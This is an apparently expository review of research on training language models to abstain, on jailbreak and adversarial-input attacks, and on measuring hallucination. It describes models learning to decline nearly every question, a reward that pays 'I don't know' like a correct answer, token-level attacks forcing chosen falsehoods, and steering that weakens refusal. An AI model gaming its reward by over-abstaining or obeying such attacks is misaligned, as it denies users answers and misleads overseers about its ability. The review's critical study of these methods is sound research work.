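*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied r while training two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. Each question had four possible answers and an "I don't know" option. The table shows the percentages of questions each model got right, got wrong and declined.

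| r | Minimum chance of being right | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

With r = −0.5, both models stopped abstaining. The formula predicts this, because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. With r = 0.3, Qwen's errors and correct answers each fell by about 17 percentage points. This is better than declining at random, which would have removed more than two correct answers for each error avoided.

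Granite declined every question when r was 0.3, although it should still have answered any it was more than 65% likely to get right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's drop to answering none is far too large to be chance.

Rewarding abstention had no such effect on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite output "I don't know" on only 0.03% of them, so Jha and colleagues had almost no abstentions to reward. Training with r = −0.25 raised its correct answers from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained.

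### How training can end in silence

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of collapse. A common training method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every abstention scores above the group's average. The division cancels out the size of the difference, so the model gets the same push towards abstaining whether r is 0.3 or −0.9. Early in training, these groups outnumber the other mixed groups that include abstentions, so the model may learn to abstain before it learns to answer better. Once it abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and it learns nothing more from them.

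KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, rewards the model for abstaining when none of its sampled responses is correct, and penalises it for abstaining otherwise. For some examples in the first stage of training, KARL rewards only correct answers, which gives the model time to improve before it learns to abstain.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and also tested it on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The table again shows the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer.

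| Method | Natural Questions | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0 |
| Fixed rewards (+1, −1, r = 0) | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |

In the comparison its researchers highlight, KARL cut errors on Natural Questions by 38.6 points and raised correct answers by 4 points relative to a model with no further training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised them by 17.6 points. Compared with a model trained this way, KARL made 27 points fewer errors but also gave 13.6 points fewer correct answers. The first comparison hides much of the loss of correct answers from abstention, because training also improved the model's answers.

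*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also sets a different reward for each question. Before the main training, the researchers estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly. The model then earns more for abstaining on questions it is less likely to get right, and an extra penalty discourages it from abstaining too often or too rarely.

### Questions with no answer

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to recognise questions that lack necessary information, such as a request for the value of x² + y when y is never defined. The model received 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

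If training rewards abstaining only on defective questions, even a hopeless guess at an answerable question scores better than abstaining. The model learns to spot defective questions, but not to predict when it will get a valid question wrong. Such training may do little to stop it from inventing an obscure person's birthday.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
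|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No penalty for wrongly declining | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 did not sacrifice performance on answerable questions. This is true compared with the original model, but Abstain-R1's accuracy on these questions was 10 points lower than that of a version trained without unanswerable questions. Abstain-R1 also declined to answer about 20 points more of them than that version did, so roughly half of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer. But it declined most of the unanswerable questions, which the other version nearly always tried to answer.

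### Better calibration or more declining?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

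Calibration matters because the rule p > (1 + r) / 2 only works if the model estimates p accurately. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers but gets only 60 right. With a threshold of 65%, it will answer every question. Lowering its confidence to 60% on every question would make it calibrated on average, but it would decline them all. Both versions assign the same confidence to right and wrong answers. To abstain well, a model also needs to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

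A model can also learn to abstain more often without becoming more accurate on the questions it answers. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Granite on medical questions after replacing a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know", then trained it by reinforcement learning with r = 0. The resulting model got 13% of questions right, got 14% wrong and declined 73%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 48%, the same as before any training. Without the random abstentions, training with r = 0 produced a model that declined a similar share of questions but was right on about 71% of those it answered. Each model answered fewer than 30 questions, so these accuracies are rough.

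Zhang and colleagues found signs of a real improvement in calibration. In one version of R-Tuning, they had the original model answer each training question ten times, then labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". The model trained this way had a lower calibration error than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. It also answered more questions correctly, which surprised the researchers. They hypothesize that learning to predict uncertainty changes the model's internal representations in a way that helps with easier questions.

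### Inside the decision to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why ten models with 3–14 billion parameters answer questions that they should decline. The questions either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the necessary information. The researchers compared the model's scores for possible first tokens:

Δ = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention.

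If Δ is positive, the model will probably answer. The sign of Δ matched what the models actually did 97.6% of the time.

Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models must have had some information about which questions to decline. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Δ was positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

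Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so Nguyen and colleagues could look for the components that matter most. They gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. The gates on about 5% of the components typically resisted this pressure. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tended to be in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

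Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold mostly made the models decline more often. They answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%).

A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately did much better, cutting wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% and raising the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. If half the questions were answerable, this implies that it also let through a smaller share of the unanswerable ones, about 25%. The models therefore contained information that they were not using well. The study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so we don't know whether the same components could help a model avoid them.

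### Fine-tuning can make models abstain less

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to abstain. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 32.5% of Natural Questions when prompted to abstain if uncertain. After fine-tuning on questions with their correct answers, it declined none. The share of questions it answered correctly rose from 23.0% to 30.1%, but the share it answered incorrectly rose from 44.5% to 69.9%. This is probably because none of the training examples included an abstention.

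A small part of the fine-tuning data can have a large effect on how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used a statistical method to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected abstention. Replacing the responses in these examples, 2.5% of the dataset, with abstentions made four models decline more unanswerable questions, while replacing them with definite answers made the models decline fewer. Rewriting randomly chosen examples changed the models' behaviour much less.

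Many defences against adversarial inputs involve fine-tuning, so they might change how often a model abstains even if their designers never intended this.

### When does abstention stop an attack?

A rule based on uncertainty can catch adversarial inputs as well as difficult questions, because it does not depend on why the model is uncertain. Suppose an attacker edits a film review one word at a time and stops as soon as the classifier's label changes. The classifier may then give the wrong label a probability of only 51%. Its entropy would be about 0.69 nats, the maximum for two labels. A threshold of 0.6 would block this answer but allow one with a probability of 90%, which has an entropy of 0.33.

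The attacker could get around this rule by continuing to edit until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. The attacks in *LLM Lies* search for tokens that make a chosen falsehood as likely as possible, which can also lower the entropy. The threshold missed 38.5% of the altered questions and 53.9% of the meaningless prompts, even though Yao and colleagues did not design the attacks to evade it.

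Uncertainty also doesn't reveal errors that a model makes confidently. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, asked GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" All three confidently named Quasimodo, a fictional character, so comparing their answers would not expose the mistake.

A threshold that works for one task may be useless for another. If a classifier chooses between three labels, as on FEVER, the entropy over those labels cannot exceed 1.10 nats, so a threshold of 1.6 would never block an answer. Results also varied by task in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, where 12 models abstained whenever Δ was negative. On average, they made the right decision for 87% of questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, but only 67% from SelfAware, which mixes answerable and unanswerable ones. Some of this gap may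 be because SelfAware is harder. The small classifier, which had not trained on either dataset, raised these figures to 92% and 76%.

Abstention training can also transfer badly to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues described the ability to decline as a general skill that carries over, but Wen and colleagues cite other researchers who found that it often does not. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, R-Tuning on Natural Questions reduced Llama's correct answers on ARC-Challenge from 81.7% to 10.3%, because the model declined almost 88% of the questions. A model trained with KARL on the same dataset still got 80% of ARC-Challenge right, so training a model to abstain on one task need not greatly reduce its accuracy on another.

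## Do defended models hallucinate less when hallucination is measured directly?

There is little direct evidence that defended models hallucinate less than undefended ones. Two prompts meant to stop jailbreaks made vision-language models, which answer questions about images, more accurate on hallucination tests, but those prompts also told the models to think first or look more carefully. Researchers who trained image encoders to resist attacks report fewer hallucinations than with earlier robust encoders, but that comparison doesn't show whether there are fewer than with an ordinary encoder. In one experiment, truthfulness conflicted with safety, as pushing a text model towards truthfulness made it comply with more harmful requests.

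### Are hallucinations a kind of adversarial example?

In *LLM Lies*, Yao and colleagues argue that hallucinations may be "another view of adversarial examples". If they are right, training a model to resist adversarial inputs might also make it hallucinate less.

Yao and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns a single attention block. Its output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with weights that sum to 1. If an attacker changes every token's embedding into that of one chosen token, the block averages identical vectors, so it outputs that token's vector whatever the weights are. They conclude that an attacker can get any response from a model by perturbing its input.

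The proof sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it allows large edits such as changing every word of a question to "Barry". The same method would also force a model to give a true answer. The proof therefore concerns an attacker's control over a model and does not explain why models state falsehoods when nobody is attacking them.

Changing a few tokens in an ordinary question produced the falsehood the attacker had chosen 92% of the time in Vicuna-7B and 54% of the time in Llama 2 7B. Strings of meaningless tokens did so 81% of the time in Vicuna and 31% in Llama 2. Lengthening the strings from 10 tokens to 30 raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 23% to 65%.

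Some of the edits hinted at the false answer. A model named Barry Diller as Apple's founder when the question contained "Barry". When "Napole" was added to a question about the president during the American Civil War, the model answered Napoleon. When a question about the capital of France contained "UK", the model answered "London". These models were easy to mislead, but when a model invents a birthday in reply to a plain question, the cause is something other than a wrong name in the prompt.

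Robustness would not necessarily correct such an invention. A robust model's answer changes little when its input changes a little, so a robust model that wrongly gives 15 June as Kalai's birthday would also give 15 June when somebody rewords the question. Robust training could help if the model gave the wrong date for one wording but the right date for most others. Researchers could estimate how common such errors are by rewording clean questions that a model gets wrong and counting how often the answer becomes correct. Yao and colleagues did not test a robustly trained model. They considered adversarial training too costly for large language models and proposed their entropy threshold instead.

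### Do jailbreaks and hallucinations have the same mathematics?

*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks and hallucinations as similar optimisation problems, which would explain why a defence against one might reduce the other.

Their jailbreak loss is −log p(y*), where y* is the harmful reply the attacker wants. It falls as that reply becomes more likely. Their hallucination loss instead concerns attention:

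sum over i of [ −log Aᵢₜ + λ × (sum over j ≠ t of log Aᵢⱼ) ].

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that output position i gives to input token j, t is a token chosen in advance, and λ is a weight. Minimising this loss moves attention towards token t and away from all the others.

This loss has no term for whether the model's output is true. Jin and colleagues reason that a model hallucinates when it attends to the wrong tokens, but the formula is the same whether t is the wrong token or the right one. For example, in the question "Who founded Apple?", concentrating attention on "Apple" might well help the model answer correctly.

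The first of their two claims is that these losses converge to the same value as attention concentrates on token t and the model's output concentrates on y*, provided that λ approaches zero. The proof assumes the losses are equal and derives the attention weights that equality would require, so it does not show that the losses become equal.

A simple calculation suggests that defended models need not hallucinate less. When λ is 0, the hallucination loss falls to 0 if token t receives all the attention. If the model's raw score for the next harmful token is 10, and its scores for the other 31,999 tokens in the vocabulary have fallen to 0, as the claim assumes, the jailbreak loss for that token is log(1 + 31,999e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.9. This loss approaches 0 only if the score of 10 also keeps growing.

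The second claim, that the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, requires a large λ. No single value of λ satisfies both claims. The argument for the second claim is that both gradients contain a term for how attention responds to changes in the input. But a loss that rewarded *correct* answers would also depend on attention, so its gradient would contain the same term.

Jin and colleagues took 50 questions from Yao and colleagues and minimised each loss for 80 steps on two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Both losses fell, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the procedure was minimising both. The gradients were much more similar than expected by chance, with cosine similarities above 0.93. For MiniGPT-4, the cosine similarity rose from 0.934 at λ = 0.1 to 0.968 at λ = 100, so the gradients were already closely aligned at a small λ, which the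 second claim does not cover.

A useful control would be a third loss unrelated to either problem, such as the loss on a harmless, correct reply. If its gradient also had a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the other two gradients, the similarity would not be specific to jailbreaks and hallucinations. The researchers also turned off image inputs for these experiments, although their hallucination tests use images.

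### What did the jailbreak-defence prompts change?

Jin and colleagues compared two jailbreak-defence prompts, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static, with two methods built to reduce hallucination, VCD and OPERA. They used two collections of 500 questions about images, HallusionBench and AutoHallusion, which vision-language models often answer incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

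| Test and model | No defence | Goal Prioritization | AdaShield-Static | VCD | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, LLaVA-1.5 | 19.6 | 32.4 | 30.2 | 35.6 | 42.8 |
| HallusionBench, MiniGPT-4 | 15.2 | 30.4 | 28.6 | 33.2 | 41.2 |
| AutoHallusion, LLaVA-1.5 | 15.4 | 28.6 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| AutoHallusion, MiniGPT-4 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 25.8 | 36.4 | 37.8 |

The defence prompts raised scores in all eight comparisons, by 10.6 to 15.2 points. If the percentages cover all 500 questions, Goal Prioritization raised LLaVA-1.5's correct answers on HallusionBench from 98 to 162. Refusals could not have produced this gain unless the graders excluded them from the total or counted them as correct. But the results don't include an abstention rate, so the other 338 replies could be any mixture of false answers and refusals, and we cannot tell how much the share of false answers fell.

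The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Guessing is right about half the time on a yes/no question, such as whether two lines are equally long. If most of the questions had this format, 19.6% and 32.4% would both be far worse than guessing. The images may have systematically misled the model, or the graders may have required more than a correct "yes" or "no". Alternatively, many replies may have contained no clear answer, in which case a prompt could raise the score by making answers easier to recognise.

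Goal Prioritization makes the model write its "internal thoughts" before a labelled final response, and AdaShield-Static tells the model to examine the image and text carefully before it answers. Either instruction might make answers about images more accurate even without any mention of safety. Adversarial scenario extrapolation has the same problem, since extra reasoning could explain its higher scores. A fair control would keep the instructions to think and look carefully but remove everything about harmful requests.

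Jin and colleagues also found the reverse effect, with methods for reducing hallucination making a jailbreak less successful. FigStep, which puts a harmful request into an image as text, succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 82.2% of the time. VCD reduced this to 30.6% and OPERA to 34.8%, close to the 27.8% with the jailbreak defense AdaShield-Static. Both change how the model distributes its attention. They may have made the model more careful, or just worse at reading text in images, which would also stop the attack. Testing whether the model could still read harmless text in images would help distinguish these explanations.

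Both defences are prompts that leave the model's weights unchanged, so these results provide little evidence about robust training, even if the shared-mechanism theory is right.

### When truthfulness weakens refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) applied two existing methods for making answers more truthful, ITI and TruthX, to the text model Llama 3 8B. Both raised its score on TruthfulQA, but the model also complied with more harmful requests.

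They then looked for a single internal direction associated with falsehood by fine-tuning the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, allowing only a very small change to its weights. This produced a vector that they could scale by a number α and add to the model's internal representations. A positive α pushes the model towards false answers and a negative α pushes it away from them. AdvBench and StrongReject are collections of harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model gives an unsafe reply.

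| α | TruthfulQA correct (%) | AdvBench attack success (%) | StrongReject attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Moving from α = −2 to α = −3 raised the model's TruthfulQA score by fewer than five points but raised attack success on AdvBench by about 26 points. At α = −5, the model answered 26.1% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly and gave unsafe replies to about three quarters of the AdvBench requests.

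Strong steering may also have damaged the model more generally. Some of the unsafe replies begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited to talk about", which look like failed refusals. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how much of the rise in unsafe replies comes from disturbance alone. The steering direction also came from TruthfulQA, so the gain on other TruthfulQA questions may partly reflect that test's unusual focus on misconceptions. The scores are hard to compare with other work. Zou and colleagues reported 51.7% for Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, against 14.4% here, so the two teams must have scored it differently.

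To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues studied attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. They turned off one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of a right answer and of a wrong answer fell:

C = fall for the wrong answer − fall for the right answer.

For example, if turning off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, then C is 0.4 and the head favours the wrong answer. The researchers used the same method to find heads that favour refusing a harmful request over complying with it. Many heads favoured both wrong answers and refusals. Disrupting the top 20 shared heads made the model give more unsafe replies.

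This is good evidence that the shared heads contribute to refusal. It is weaker evidence about why steering changes refusal, because the researchers identified the refusal heads using 157 harmful requests that had already succeeded against the steered model. Heads that steering affects were therefore more likely to be identified. A representative set of harmful requests might have produced a smaller overlap.

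### A proposed repair

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal for the same reason. Learning a task suppresses heads that favour wrong answers, and some of these heads also support refusal.

To prevent this, they train a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a head's activity down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They pick out the features linked to refusal but not to wrong answers. During fine-tuning, they remove from each update g the part that would alter those features:

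g′ = g − Π(g),

where Π(g) is the part of g that lies in the space spanned by the refusal features. The model can still learn in every other direction. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Fine-tuning | Average accuracy, seven tasks (%) | AdvBench attack success (%) | StrongReject attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
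| Ordinary | 68.7 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| LoRA | 76.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| With protected refusal features | 75.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Mahmoud and colleagues' method raised average accuracy by about six points over ordinary fine-tuning, from 68.7% to 75.09%. They report a gain of about 19 points because they give the average for ordinary fine-tuning as 56.15%, but the seven scores they list average 68.7%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, is a fairer comparison because their method uses it too. Compared with LoRA, protecting the refusal features lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and nearly eliminated the unsafe replies.

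The choice of features seems to matter. When the researchers protected randomly chosen features instead, attack success on AdvBench was 3.1%, about the same as with LoRA alone. The repair therefore preserves refusal. Its effect on hallucination is less clear, because none of the seven tasks measures false statements in free text. Six test common sense, science or reading, and the seventh is labeling film reviews.

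### Can both findings be true?

Jin and colleagues found that truthfulness and safety improved together, while Mahmoud and colleagues found that one improved at the expense of the other. These results are compatible, because a change to components that two behaviours share could help both or only one. A prompt that asks for careful thought might improve any kind of answer. Steering along one direction changes whatever that direction affects, including refusal.

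The models also differed in how safe they were to begin with. Without a defence, more than 80% of the jailbreaks worked on LLaVA-1.5, so almost anything that made it more cautious could improve its safety. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies to only 0.8% of AdvBench requests before steering, so its safety could hardly improve but could get much worse.

Anyone adding a defence needs to know whether stronger refusal makes a model less truthful. Mahmoud and colleagues raise this question, but most of their experiments change truthfulness and then measure refusal. Their closest test of the reverse is the α = 1 row, where TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 3.7 points and AdvBench attack success fell from about four requests in 500 to one. That change in safety is too small to mean much. Circuit breakers offer a better test. They left Llama 3 8B's TruthfulQA score unchanged, so stronger safety need not reduce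 truthfulness.

### ARREST: a different meaning of "adversarial"

Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, measured the accuracy of short free-text answers, which is closer to hallucination than a multiple-choice score. The "A" in the name stands for "adversarial", but the method does not train on inputs that an attacker has altered. It trains two small networks against each other while the language model stays fixed:

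1. Record the model's internal state when its prompt contains a question together with the correct answer.
2. Record its state when the prompt contains only the question.
3. Train a corrector to make the second kind of state resemble the first, and a critic to tell corrected states from real ones. The corrector improves by fooling the critic.
4. Apply the corrector at one layer when the model answers new questions.

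The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that counted as truthful. Self-Reflection makes the model review its own answers, and Activation Decoding changes how the model chooses each word.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| Self-Reflection | 27.8 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Activation Decoding | 23.8 | 44.2 | 16.3 | 13.6 |
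| ARREST | 26.9 | 49.2 | 19.7 | 22.4 |

ARREST had the best score on three of the four tests, and its gain on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, is very large. ARREST's network, which is trained on internal states, is unlikely to have taught the model that many new facts. Activation Decoding also raised the TriviaQA score by 34 points without any training, so the model must already have been able to produce many of the newly correct answers.

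The scoring method may account for part of the gain. Dasgupta and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 0.5 on BLEURT, an automated measure of how close its meaning is to that of a reference answer. The models could write up to 64 tokens, and one that gave the right name and then rambled might score below 0.5. A corrector could therefore raise the score by shortening answers, without removing any false statements. "I don't know" would probably score below 0.5 as well. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how often the models answered correctly than of how often they said something false.

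The corrector also transferred unevenly to new questions. With Llama 2 7B, a corrector trained on TyDiQA scored 50.3% on TruthfulQA, higher than the 47.0% from one trained on TruthfulQA itself. But correctors trained on either dataset scored just under 12% on CoQA, below the uncorrected model's 15.1%. CoQA's questions form a conversation about a passage, so a correction that helps a model recall facts may interfere with its use of a text.

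Dasgupta and colleagues trained separate correctors for safety. The better of two versions cut attack success against Llama 2 7B on AdvBench from 84% to 46%. They did not test whether the safety corrector changes factual accuracy, or whether the factual one changes safety. They argue that factual and safety failures come from the same kind of "misalignment" in the model's internal states, but separate correctors could each fix one problem even if the two problems were unrelated.

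### Robust image encoders

Adversarially trained image encoders provide a more direct test of robust training. Many vision-language models, including LLaVA, use CLIP's encoder to turn an image into vectors that a language model can use. An attacker can control what the model writes by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A common hallucination in these models is describing something that is not in the picture.

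Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compared two ways of making the encoder robust. The older method, TeCoA, trains it to classify perturbed photographs correctly. Their own method, FARE, minimises

max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where x is a clean image, z a slightly perturbed version of it, φ the encoder in training and φ₀ the original encoder. FARE therefore teaches the new encoder to give a perturbed image the same representation that the original encoder gave the clean one.

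FARE trains the new encoder to copy the original on clean images, so if training succeeded perfectly, the vision-language model would hallucinate on those images exactly as often as before.

The next table shows LLaVA-1.5's scores with each encoder. A number after a method's name is the largest change allowed to a pixel during training, in units of 1/255 of the full brightness range. The averages cover two image-captioning tests, whose scores can exceed 100, and two tests of answering questions about images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

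| Encoder | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions | Average of four tests | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| FARE, 2 | 109.9 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| FARE, 4 | 102.4 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 26.3 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 98.4 | 66.9 | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 88.3 | 63.2 | 55.2 | 24.0 |

All four robust encoders did worse than the original CLIP on clean images, and training with larger perturbations made the drop bigger. Schlarmann and colleagues report that LLaVA hallucinates less with FARE than with TeCoA. But TeCoA had lost about 15 to 21 points on clean images, so an encoder could easily cause less hallucination than TeCoA and still cause more than the original CLIP.

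One of their examples shows how robust training can make a model describe a picture incorrectly. Given an unaltered picture, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP described a busy city street full of people and traffic. With TeCoA, it described a large group of people standing in a parking lot. With FARE, it again described a busy street.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the accuracy loss on clean images by training CLIP adversarially from the start instead of adapting a finished encoder. They then trained LLaVA itself to predict the right words from perturbed images. This second stage required the robust encoder, because with ordinary CLIP it produced a model that did not work at all.

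Their adversarially trained encoder classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary CLIP. Under attack, it classified 60% correctly and the ordinary one 0%. On other clean images, it recognised sketches better than the ordinary encoder (68.3% against 61.0%) but did worse on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions (63.3% against 71.7%). The new encoder is also larger and was trained on a different, larger dataset, so the gains may not come from adversarial training.

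Wang and colleagues report that their LLaVA hallucinates far less than versions built on TeCoA or FARE. They claim only that its clean performance, including on hallucination, is close to that of a version built on ordinary CLIP. Better robust training therefore seems to have removed the extra hallucination caused by earlier robust training, without making the model more truthful than an undefended one.

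### Would the same hold for text?

Results for images may not carry over to text. Vision-language models hallucinate partly because they misread the image, and a better encoder can find the right answer there. A question about someone's birthday doesn't contain the date, so a model that never learned it can't get it by reading the question more robustly.

A closer equivalent in text is a retrieval-augmented model, which answers from documents it has looked up. One document may contain the correct answer while another is irrelevant or misleading. Training the model to answer correctly despite misleading documents could plausibly reduce its false statements on ordinary searches too, because these also return unhelpful pages. To test this, researchers would have to give the model the same unaltered documents before and after training, and count its correct answers, false answers and abstentions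 separately.

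## How can an experiment tell better answers from fewer answers?

The most direct test is to make the defended and undefended models answer every question and compare how many they get right. If the defended model gets no more right, any gain in its accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer comes from abstention. Comparing the two models when they answer the same share of questions also shows whether the defended model is better at choosing which answers to withhold.

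### Reporting all three outcomes

At a minimum, an experiment should report right, wrong and declined answers separately. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for 25 models. Each question asks for an overview of a randomly chosen entity, such as a person, business or painting, and for three specific facts about it. An automated filter sorts responses into those that decline, those that resemble a reference description of the entity ("aligned") and those that don't ("hallucinated").

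| Share of responses (%) | Aligned | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.80 | 30.00 | 31.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.80 | 58.67 | 2.53 |

Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often as Llama, but both models recognised the same share of entities. The 28.67-point gap in hallucination comes entirely from Llama abstaining more often.

An aligned response can still contain false details, so a second stage checks the three facts. Slightly more than half of these facts were wrong in both models' aligned responses (52.5% for Llama and 51.7% for Gemma). This works out to each model getting only about 18–19% of all the requested facts right, although a reader who saw only the hallucination rates might conclude that Llama knew much more.

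These totals don't show what Llama would have written about the 31% of entities it declined to describe. It might have described most of them correctly, or none.

### Forcing the model to answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by using forced answering to test Binary RAR, a form of reinforcement learning meant to reduce hallucination. During training, another model compares each response with documents from the web. The response earns a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer.

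The researchers tested Qwen3-8B twice on GPQA and on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. They let the model answer "I don't know" in one run and asked for its best guess in the other. They reported error rates and answered-only accuracy, which are enough to calculate the share of questions the model answered and the share it got right. For example, the trained model answered 44.8% of the PopQA questions and got 40.2% of those right, so it answered 18.0% of all the PopQA questions correctly.

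| Test and model (%) | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answered-only accuracy | Forced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, original | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| PopQA, Binary RAR | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 40.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, original | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 49.4 | 48.2 |
| GPQA, Binary RAR | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 60.9 | 48.8 |

On PopQA, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer nearly doubled, while the number of correct answers fell. When the model had to answer every question, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, so almost the whole gain came from abstention. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because the model gave far fewer false answers and kept its knowledge, but the results don't show that its answers got better.

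The forced run also gives a rough idea of how well the model chose which questions to decline. It got 20.6% right when it had to answer everything and 18.0% when it could abstain, which it did on 55.2% of questions. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have got about 5% of the declined questions right (2.6 of 55.2 points). The same calculation for GPQA gives 17%, which is lower than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some answers may have changed between the two prompts, so these figures are approximate.

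How researchers can force an answer depends on what causes the abstention. If a separate check blocks uncertain answers, they can switch it off and read the answers it would have blocked. If the model itself has learned to abstain, they have to ask for a best guess or, on a multiple-choice test, compare the probabilities of the options other than abstaining. Some models will still decline, so researchers should report how many questions go unanswered.

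A rise in forced accuracy is good evidence of better answers, but a fall is harder to interpret because a model trained to abstain may guess badly when a prompt requires an answer, even if it has lost no knowledge.

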